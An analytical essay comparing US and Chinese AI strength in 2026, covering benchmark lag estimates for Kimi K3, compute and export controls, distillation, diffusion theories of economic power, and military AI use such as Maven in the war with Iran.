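The strongest case that China has caught up rests on Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Arena's tests of web-page coding. In general conversation it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

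In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the US frontier on different measures. The lag was about a month and a half on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months on Epoch's index. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind an American model seven months older.

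All three results can be right. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a task, and Kimi K3 is very good at those. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none seriously tested mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports cyber scores well below those of the best American models. Kimi K3 has caught up in some kinds of coding, which is valuable. Overall, though, an American lead of five or six months fits the evidence better than one of a few weeks, and thezvi's median guess was six months.

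China's measured lag depends on the date as well as the test. On Epoch's scores, it was seven months the day before Kimi K3 came out and just over four months on the day of release. No other Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 by 1 September, so by then the lag had grown back to about six months. Headlines tend to follow releases, when the gap looks smallest.

Opinion had shifted again by late November, when Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on copying. A nine-month lag would be at the high end of the recent range, but it wouldn't require a sudden collapse. If no Chinese model had improved on Kimi K3 by late November, its lag on Epoch's index would have reached almost nine months simply because time had passed.

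### Chips, power, money and people

The United States has a much larger lead in compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. In May 2025, it had about 75 percent of the combined performance of the AI computing clusters in Epoch's count, while China had 15 percent. The count covered only clusters that researchers could find, and Chinese operators have good reasons to keep theirs secret.

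More recent estimates are larger and vaguer. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Chinese executives estimated that American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times the size of China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, who was in charge of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. One analyst in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suspected that the executives' remarks were meant to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips.

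A lead in compute does not produce a proportionate lead in model performance. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, though it calls that number speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later and scored within a point of Grok 4, but took about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth as many. Matching an existing model seems to need far less compute than being the first to reach that level.

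Compute matters more directly once a model exists, because every copy needs chips to run on. OpenAI has proposed comparing countries by their inference compute, meaning their capacity for running models. This is a better measure of national strength than a ranking of the best models. If two countries had equally good models and one had five times the capacity, it could run about five times as many copies at once, each writing software or analysing intelligence. But the measure would be hard to apply, because companies rarely publish how many chips they own or how they divide them between training and running models. Analysts would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as American.

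China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity much faster. For now this helps China less than it might, because extra power cannot make up for a shortage of chips. The electricity would become a serious advantage if China could make enough chips of its own.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. Chinese laboratories can raise money when investors are enthusiastic. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July, on revenue of $105 million the year before. However, US restrictions limit which chips it can buy with that money.

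The United States and China are closer in talent than in the other three inputs. China's universities produce a very large share of the world's leading AI researchers, many of whom have gone to work in the United States. This American advantage depends on visas and on how welcome Chinese scientists feel, and both can change faster than a chip factory can be built.

### What keeps the United States ahead

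Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. President Trump has since loosened the policy by approving exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip two generations behind the company's newest, Rubin. According to Eye on China, Beijing instructed agents in January 2026 to block H200 imports, and officials told Chinese companies not to buy the chips unless they had to. Beijing apparently prefers slower progress in AI now to continued dependence on an American supplier.

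The controls seem to limit how many people China can serve more than how good its best model is. Eye on China argues that they haven't produced a significant gap between the best models. Yet Moonshot was so short of compute after releasing Kimi K3 that it had to stop taking new subscribers, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a summary of reporting in the South China Morning Post. Fedasiuk also thinks China has caught up in models but that the controls are slowing its expansion. Nobody knows how good China's best model would have been with unlimited chips, so the effect on quality could be larger than it looks.

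American laboratories also have models that the public comparisons leave out. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview to a restricted group of users in April 2026, and its own staff had access to a version from 24 February. Scaling01 estimates its score on Epoch's scale at 161, well above Kimi K3's 157. If current trends continue, China would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, based on Chinese models as a whole, or in under nine months based on Moonshot's models alone. The range of possible dates is wide. Scaling01 also suggests that American laboratories test their models more thoroughly for safety before release, which could hide another month of the lead. China's lag behind the best American model, released or not, is therefore probably longer than outsiders can measure.

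### How China catches up

Chinese laboratories publish much of what they make. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, contrasts American bets on expensive frontier models with a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid use. When DeepSeek releases a model with a technical report, Moonshot and Z.ai can study and build on both. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* observes that the leading Chinese laboratories are now much closer to each other than to the American ones, as one would expect if they were learning from each other's work. But openness helps a follower more than a leader. American laboratories can read the same reports and download the same models, so China would find it hard to build a long lead this way.

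Distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs, is the most disputed route. A laboratory sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Both methods let the laboratory skip some of the expensive trial and error that went into building the stronger model.

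The White House and all the leading American laboratories accuse Chinese companies of illicitly distilling American models, according to CFR, and Anthropic says it has traced such campaigns to Chinese laboratories. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum against the practice, and Congress took up bills on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions but said the administration still supported open models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the industry widely accepts distillation and that Washington is using the charge of theft for political purposes. The paper is right that the technique is widely accepted, since companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but the dispute is about using it on someone else's model without permission.

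Distillation probably explains some of China's catch-up, but nobody outside the laboratories can say how much. Scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, even though American laboratories have more compute. Distillation would explain that, but so would the ordinary advantage of following a path that someone else has found, or heavy practice on the skills that public tests reward. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also account for that model's unevenness.

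Copying is also limited to models that a laboratory can query. If American companies keep their best models private, or get better at spotting mass querying, Chinese laboratories will have less to learn from. The crackdown is therefore a plausible cause of a longer lag in late 2026, though one autumn is too short a time to be sure.

Theft could remove the lag much more suddenly. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Those files could help a rival build better infrastructure over several years. Stealing a frontier model's trained parameters would help far more in the short run, but the lag would start growing again with the next American release unless the thief had also learned how to build such models.

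Smugglers bring banned chips into China despite US export controls. US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to CFR. They have not proved this publicly, but DeepSeek's report on V4 does not name the training chips, although its report on the previous version did. If the officials are right, the controls did not stop one of China's best laboratories from getting advanced chips, but that laboratory still depends on American hardware.

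Domestic chips are China's slowest route to more computing power, but possibly its most important. DeepSeek designed V4 to run efficiently on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. But Chinese AI companies "can't get the volume" from domestic chipmakers, the consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent, partly because American restrictions on manufacturing equipment limit how many chips they can produce. Huawei could end China's dependence on Nvidia for running models long before it does so for training them.

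## From an AI lead to economic strength

An American lead of about six months in AI models adds nothing to national power until people use the models. The economic gain comes mostly from firms producing more with the workers and machines they already have. A richer state can afford more ships and more research, and its rivals have more to lose if it closes its markets to them. Political scientists disagree about which step in this process decides who gets ahead.

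### Two theories of technology and power

The older view, the leading-sector theory, holds that a few new industries grow much faster than the rest of the economy, as cotton textiles did in the first industrial revolution. The state whose firms dominate such an industry earns unusually high profits until its rivals catch up, and can spend them on further inventions and its armed forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who sums up the theory as hegemony through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". If the theory is right, ownership of the companies that everyone else has to pay matters most in AI.

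Jeffrey Ding rejects this theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a book he debates with Drezner, Wei and colleagues in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025). He thinks power shifts through general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses across most of the economy. The gains come from thousands of ordinary firms becoming somewhat more productive, and they can take decades to arrive. The state that spreads the technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it. Ding thinks "skill infrastructure" helps most with this, meaning schools and training systems that produce many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

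A government that accepts the leading-sector theory should stop its inventions from leaking abroad, while one that accepts Ding's theory should care more about training engineers. Ding criticizes Washington for fixating on leaks and argues that turning away Chinese students would shrink America's own supply of AI engineers.

### Ding's three cases

Ding attributes Britain's rise to the spread of machinery through many trades, while most accounts focus on cotton mills. He argues that machinery spread so widely because Britain had so many mechanics and engineers. Mechanics' institutes taught them at night, and trade associations put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

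In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American factories adopted in one industry after another. American firms also applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans who had pioneered much of the science.

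Japan in the 1980s is the clearest case against the leading-sector theory. By that theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States because its firms dominated consumer electronics. Instead, computers spread faster and further through the American economy, especially in services, and American productivity growth accelerated in the 1990s.

These cases show that leading an important new industry isn't enough. They are weaker evidence that diffusion caused each outcome, since the countries differed in many other ways. In the roundtable, David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people, and that its politicians then avoided the reforms it needed. Its economy grew by less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that Japan came close in the early 1990s, when its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total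 output reached 71 percent, compared with about 65 percent for China's total output now. This answers the population argument well, but it doesn't explain why Japan's growth stayed so low for so long afterwards. Population could also explain part of the German case, since the United States had about 76 million people in 1900 and Germany about 56 million.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding identifies good training systems partly by their results. He concedes that he doesn't specify which arrangements work; they were evening lectures in Britain and computer science degrees in the computer age. Drezner adds that the theory is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can be sure which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding points to research that counts how many fields of technology appear in the patents related to an invention. AI would presumably do well on that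 test. But it is harder to answer Drezner's other complaint that, if the gains take decades, governments will learn who won too late to affect the outcome.

### What faster growth is worth

Small differences in growth take a long time to matter. If one economy grows by *a* a year and its rival by *b*, the first economy's size relative to the second changes over *n* years by a factor of

((1 + *a*) ÷ (1 + *b*))^*n*

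If one economy grows 3 percent a year and the other 2 percent, the faster one's size relative to the other rises by about 22 percent over 20 years ((1.03 ÷ 1.02)^20 ≈ 1.22). Ding puts China's economy at 65 percent of America's. That share would fall to about 53 percent if the United States had the extra percentage point of growth, and rise to about 79 percent if China had it. Either change would affect what the two countries could afford, but would not let one dominate the other.

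If one economy grows 10 percent a year and another grows 2 percent, the faster one more than doubles in relative size in ten years ((1.10 ÷ 1.02)^10 ≈ 2.13). China grew almost that fast for three decades, but largely by adopting technology and methods that richer countries already had. No economy at the technological frontier has come close to that rate, so a gap that large would require AI to cause explosive growth.

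Estimates of how much AI will add to productivity vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. It also cites Anthropic, which estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour worked. The measures differ slightly, but Anthropic's figure for one year is larger than Acemoglu's for ten. Acemoglu used studies of much weaker models, while Anthropic extrapolated from how people use its own product.

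Even on Anthropic's figure, a lead of a few months is worth little by itself. Suppose AI adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in both countries, but China gets each improvement six months later. The American economy would then be about 0.9 percent larger, relative to China's, than if both countries had got the improvements at the same time, and this advantage would not grow. A six-month lead in models can produce a large economic gap only if the leader also uses AI more widely for years, or if AI speeds up its own progress enough to lengthen the lead.

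So far the measured economic effects of AI are small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but the NBER's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, describes the effects on productivity and jobs as small. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to appear and that America's higher productivity growth predated it. In China, Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports a September survey of only 205 executives, in which almost half of companies were disappointed. Ding's theory predicts a slow start, and computers had one too, so these results can't rule out large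 gains later. Models have also improved a great deal since the four-country survey.

### Who earns the profits

The United States is well ahead by the standard of the leading-sector theory. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure. In January 2026, investors valued Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi at $1.22 trillion combined, less than Tesla alone. But share prices reflect hopes as well as profits, and CSIS warns that American companies could be overvalued.

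Monopoly profits will be hard to keep if Chinese laboratories give similar models away. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, the Chinese share of traffic among the leading models rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to about half in April 2026. The Chinese models cost about a fifth to a quarter as much as American models of similar measured ability. But OpenRouter's users are unusually technical and price-conscious, and a separate analysis of worldwide web traffic put the Chinese share at only about 13 percent. American companies still earn a great deal from chips and cloud services even when the model running on them is free, so cheap models threaten American laboratories more than they threaten Nvidia.

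### Who uses AI more

Diffusion should be the easier theory to test, since researchers can ask people whether they use AI. In practice, the answers conflict. CSIS compares three surveys:

| Survey | What it measured | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI commercially | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
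| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

Surveys of a single country are no more consistent. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use at 17 to 20 percent of American businesses from December 2025 to May 2026, far below the 70 percent that Yotzov and colleagues found across four countries at about the same time. The surveys probably differ in what they count as use and in how much weight they give to small firms, which adopt AI less. In China, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that 97.5 percent of professionals in one survey use AI at least weekly. A recruitment website helped run that survey, and its respondents are not typical of a country with hundreds of millions of farmers and manual workers.

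How much people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. The executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter of them didn't use it at all. Xinhua, a state news agency, also cites a KPMG study in which 81 percent of Chinese firms had deployed AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69 percent worldwide. Because agents can do whole tasks, this is better evidence of serious use than a count of chatbot users, but it still doesn't measure how much work the agents do.

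Factories are China's clearest advantage. China had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, more than five times the American total of 393,700. The difference per worker is much smaller because China has many more factory workers. Most factory robots also repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. But they give China more places to install AI as it becomes able to control machines, and more engineers who know how to install it.

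Ding himself expects the United States to do better than China at spreading AI, although people often cite his theory in support of China's strategy. An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, also argues that China faces significant barriers to spreading AI across its economy. One is that relatively few Chinese firms use cloud computing, the easiest way for a business to add AI without buying its own chips. On current evidence, neither country has a clear overall lead in adoption. Use per person appears higher in the United States, while China is stronger in factories.

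### The "survey" of 1,181 firms

RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China*, published on 17 August 2026, is not based on a survey, although the newsletter China Tech Bite covered it that month under the headline *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The newsletter article describes American companies as making AI smarter while Chinese ones give it "hands and feet". Its introduction closely follows a Chinese article published a day earlier, Huxiu's *美智库* (2026). The Chinese headline uses a verb meaning to size something up, so "surveyed" is probably a loose translation.

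RAND's researchers built a dataset from public information, starting with 26,629 candidates from databases of careers, scientific papers and patents, and from lists of AI companies. They kept for-profit firms with headquarters in the United States or China that develop their own AI, and dropped any without direct evidence of this, such as a named model or a technical paper. This left 743 American firms and 438 Chinese ones. Search agents running mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in the details of each firm. People independently checked 25 firms chosen at random, and the researchers kept only the variables on which people and AI agreed more than 90 percent of the time. With a sample this small, agreement on 23 of the 25 firms would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 74 to 99 percent.

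The two countries' firms have similar technology. About 19 percent in each country build foundation models, the large general models that others adapt. They differ much more in what they make and whom they make it for:

| Share of AI developers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sell only software | 61% | 26% |
| Work in manufacturing | 15% | 30% |
| Work in transport | 15% | 26% |
| Work in energy | 6% | 12% |
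| Work in health and life sciences | 28% | 17% |
| Work in scientific research | 10% | 5% |

For example, 19 percent of firms in each country use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. American firms mostly use it to improve language models, while Chinese firms mostly use it to control robots.

The differences in this table are large enough that moderate errors in the data would not erase them. But the Chinese firms disclose less, so the dataset probably misses some of their activity. It also excludes universities and government laboratories, and counts a small start-up and the carmaker BYD as one firm each. Its main limitation is that it covers only companies that develop AI, so it doesn't measure how many factories or hospitals use their products.

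### The two national bets

CSIS describes the American approach as a bet on the most capable models. Investors have put vast sums into data centres because they expect these models to transform productivity soon. China is betting that cheaper models, adapted to particular industries, will bring returns sooner. Its main policy is AI Plus, a programme to build AI into as many industries and services as possible. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings scholar, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will "turbocharge" many sectors, rather than AGI. The Jamestown Foundation, however, thinks AGI has become central to their plans.

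China made its bet partly out of necessity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the direction of Chinese developers to constraints on their industry as well as to government policy. A laboratory that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to look for uses that need fewer of them. The chip shortage also limits deployment. The East Asian Institute's *China's AI takes off* (2026) calls it a structural weakness of the strategy and warns of overcapacity. Electric cars show how overcapacity can arise. Local governments subsidised so many competing makers that the industry's total profits fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS, even as the industry became the world leader.

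The American bet has a different weakness, which is that US growth depends heavily on technology investment. Without spending on information-processing equipment and software, the US economy would have grown by just 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. If the expected gains arrive late, investors could pull out, and spending on data centres would no longer support growth.

The two bets also help each other. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. The committee regards this as a dangerous dependence. It may well be a security risk, but when an American firm saves money by using a Chinese model, the United States gets the productivity gain. By publishing its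 models, China therefore makes it easier for the United States to win the contest that China's own strategy treats as decisive.

### Kahl's forecast of a split

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, predicts that neither country will win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), he argues that the two countries are in several competitions at once, over models, computing infrastructure, the standards and products that other countries adopt, and AI in physical systems such as robots and vehicles. A lead in one "does not automatically translate" into a lead in the others. He thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms provide the most advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology abroad and put AI into machines and factories.

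RAND's data, published seven months later, fit this forecast well. One of his reasons has weakened, however. He expected the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China to make a split more likely, but Beijing moved to block imports of the chip that same month. His forecast could also fail if the areas he lists are closely connected. A general model good enough at controlling machines could turn an American lead in software into a lead in robots, though American firms would still have to manufacture the robots.

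### Whether a frontier lead could speed diffusion

Ding's theory treats invention and diffusion as largely separate, which was reasonable for earlier technologies because a better generator did not train electricians. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it can do the work of diffusion itself. A capable agent could read a company's old software, connect it to a new system, and answer staff questions about how to use it. The country with the best agents might then adopt AI fastest, without waiting for its universities to train a generation of AI engineers.

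When the European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 companies in late 2025, they most often blamed slow AI adoption on a lack of AI skills, followed by problems of compatibility with their existing systems. Better AI agents could help with both, but they could do much less about a hospital's legal liability, a factory's ageing equipment, or managers who don't want to reorganise their departments.

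International comparisons so far give this argument little support. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have some of the world's highest rates of AI use, though neither leads at the frontier. The United States does lead, but it ranked twenty-fourth in AI use in a Microsoft report on the second half of 2025. Both small states had invested heavily in fast internet and digital training, as Ding would expect. But agents that can do a day's work without supervision were rare in 2025, so the ranking is a poor test of how much they can help adoption.

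If agents turn out to drive diffusion, China would probably have similar ones within months. But it might not have enough chips to meet demand from its offices and factories, and the American advantage in compute could then matter more to the economy than the lead in models.

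## From an AI lead to military strength

A six-month lead in models is short compared with the time armed forces take to put new technology to use. The Pentagon founded Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, in 2017 and first relied on it in a major war of its own in 2026. The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, goes too far in calling the American lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms because of such delays. A force that already has the right software can add a better model in much less time than the software took to build. But most of the work is building the software and preparing people to use it, and a better model can do only some of that work.

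### From a better model to a better force

An armed force first needs access to the model on its classified networks. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and for a long time the Pentagon had no ready substitute. Access is harder at the front. OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides its models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so troops can't build them into a weapon. An enemy would also try to cut the connection. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without a connection, but the project is at an early stage.

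The force must then connect the model to its sensors and weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the Pentagon's main AI software does this. Palantir built the system, and the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. AI models mark possible targets in drone and satellite images. The user picks a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Much of the gain therefore comes from joining databases, which doesn't require a frontier model. But the services must share their data, and in April 2025 government auditors found that restrictive data rules and duplicated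 work were still holding back the Pentagon's wider plan to connect its forces.

Training matters because operators have to know when to distrust the machine. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Philip Reiner write that military algorithms fail where the data is dirtiest, the testing weakest and the stakes highest. Doctrine, a force's settled ideas about how to fight, matters too, because poor doctrine can waste good equipment. Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) says, "Technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability." In 1940, France had tanks as good as Germany's but wasted many of them by scattering them among its infantry.

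Finally, turning an AI lead into military strength requires producing enough weapons, and enough chips to run the models. A system that finds a thousand targets is of little use to a force with a hundred missiles. *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that on its busiest day in the war with Iran, Maven handled about 20 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said his biggest fear, rather than the adversary, was whether the department could keep up with demand for computing power.

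Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, thinks these steps matter more than the technology. He told the interviewers for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". He is probably right about today's systems, but the paper also contains a good argument against him. A plan can contain a trap, such as a supply route that looks safe until several moves later. If one side's AI can see far enough ahead to set such a trap and the other's can't see far enough to avoid it, a small difference between the models could produce a sudden military advantage. This happens in chess, where both players can see the whole board, but it may be less likely in war, where each side hides much of its position.

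### The Gulf War argument

The usual historical example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 war in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

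Aschenbrenner expects AI to make technological progress ten times faster. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20- or 30-year lead of the 1991 Gulf War, but the present lead of about six months would equal only five years. He thinks a lead of a few months could still be decisive if AI rapidly improved itself.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, however, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) argues that advanced technology produced such a one-sided result in the 1991 Gulf War only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes and the coalition's troops were skilled enough to exploit them. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them fought back, more tanks than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. US Marines with 1960s tanks lost fewer tanks than the Army did with modern ones. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American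 units with the same modern tanks almost always lost to a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet tanks.

Biddle also used a computer reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment wiped out a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. The Iraqis had put their tanks behind piles of sand, which marked their positions without stopping a shell. Their lookouts also failed to warn them, so many crews were probably out of their tanks, sheltering from air attack. The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army refought the battle with these mistakes corrected and with some of the American technology removed:

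| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Exposed tanks, no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Exposed tanks only | about 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning only | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed tanks, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed tanks only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Exposed tanks, no warning | 40 |

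Almost 50 vehicles is more than 70 percent of the American force. The thermal sights could see through a sandstorm, but they couldn't detect a properly dug-in tank at long range, because it stays below ground until its own crew sees the enemy. American skill mattered as well. When the simulated regiment arrived strung out instead of in a tight formation, it lost more than 25 vehicles, even though it had all its technology and the Iraqis made both mistakes.

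The exact numbers deserve little weight because they come from a simulation of one desert battle. Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference between equally skilled ones. The results support Aschenbrenner's argument more than that conclusion suggests. Against the full range of American technology, correcting only one of their two mistakes barely helped the Iraqis. They had to correct both, and few armies fight that well.

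China's military skill is therefore an important unknown. It hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), studied the 1991 Gulf War closely, but The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that the PLA concentrated on joint operations and overlooked how much the coalition's success depended on training.

AI may also undo the distinction between technology and skill that Biddle's argument depends on. Software that spotted an approaching column, woke the crews and coordinated their artillery would have corrected several of Iraq's mistakes. AI could help a mediocre army hold out against a better one if it can get such software cheaply. If only the leader has the software, it gains skill as well as equipment, and the result could be more one-sided than in 1991. Even then, James Fearon argues in *The Artificial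 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a huge conventional advantage would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

### Adopting and copying

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains why those who invent a military innovation often don't benefit most from it. He asks how much an innovation costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations spread slowly because few states can pay for them. Those that demand reorganisation favour forces that experiment and aren't too attached to what they already do well. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but its admirals mostly saw carriers as support for battleships, and the American and Japanese navies made better use of them.

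By Horowitz's criteria, AI models are cheap for militaries to obtain, because companies have already paid to develop them for civilian customers. But militaries have to reorganise a lot to use them well. His theory therefore predicts that military AI will spread widely and that the most adaptable forces will gain the most from it, whether or not their country has the best models.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019) is more reassuring for the leader. It argues that weapons have become too complex for rivals to copy easily. Imperial Germany matched Britain's revolutionary battleship HMS *Dreadnought* within a few years, but China struggled for much longer to match America's F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. Stolen blueprints don't include the experience of thousands of engineers who have learned why earlier designs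 failed.

The two theories are compatible if we separate the model from the military that uses it. A rival can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, but it would still lack the 179 data feeds and the staff who know which ones to trust. An American lead in military AI could therefore outlast the lead in models, though it would then depend more on the Pentagon's long experience than on the newest model. The Gillis' argument applies less well to cheap drones, which Ukraine, Russia and Iran all produce in large numbers.

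### What AI did in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far of AI in targeting. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't say which earlier campaign it used for comparison. Planners prepare the targets for an opening strike in advance, so the first day's total is weak evidence of how quickly AI finds new ones.

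The best measurement comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. However, no real enemy was jamming the network. The evidence for other gains is weaker. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI turned work that took hours or even days into seconds, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Cooper gave no data. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that Maven's peak daily token use had risen by 4,425 percent, but declined to give specific examples of what the AI had achieved.

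The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, but they did not win the war. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington the target list was "mostly exhausted". In late November Iran, now under Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nobody can know how the war would have gone without AI. But AI sped up targeting, which was the part of the campaign that least needed improvement because the United States could already destroy far more than Iran could defend.

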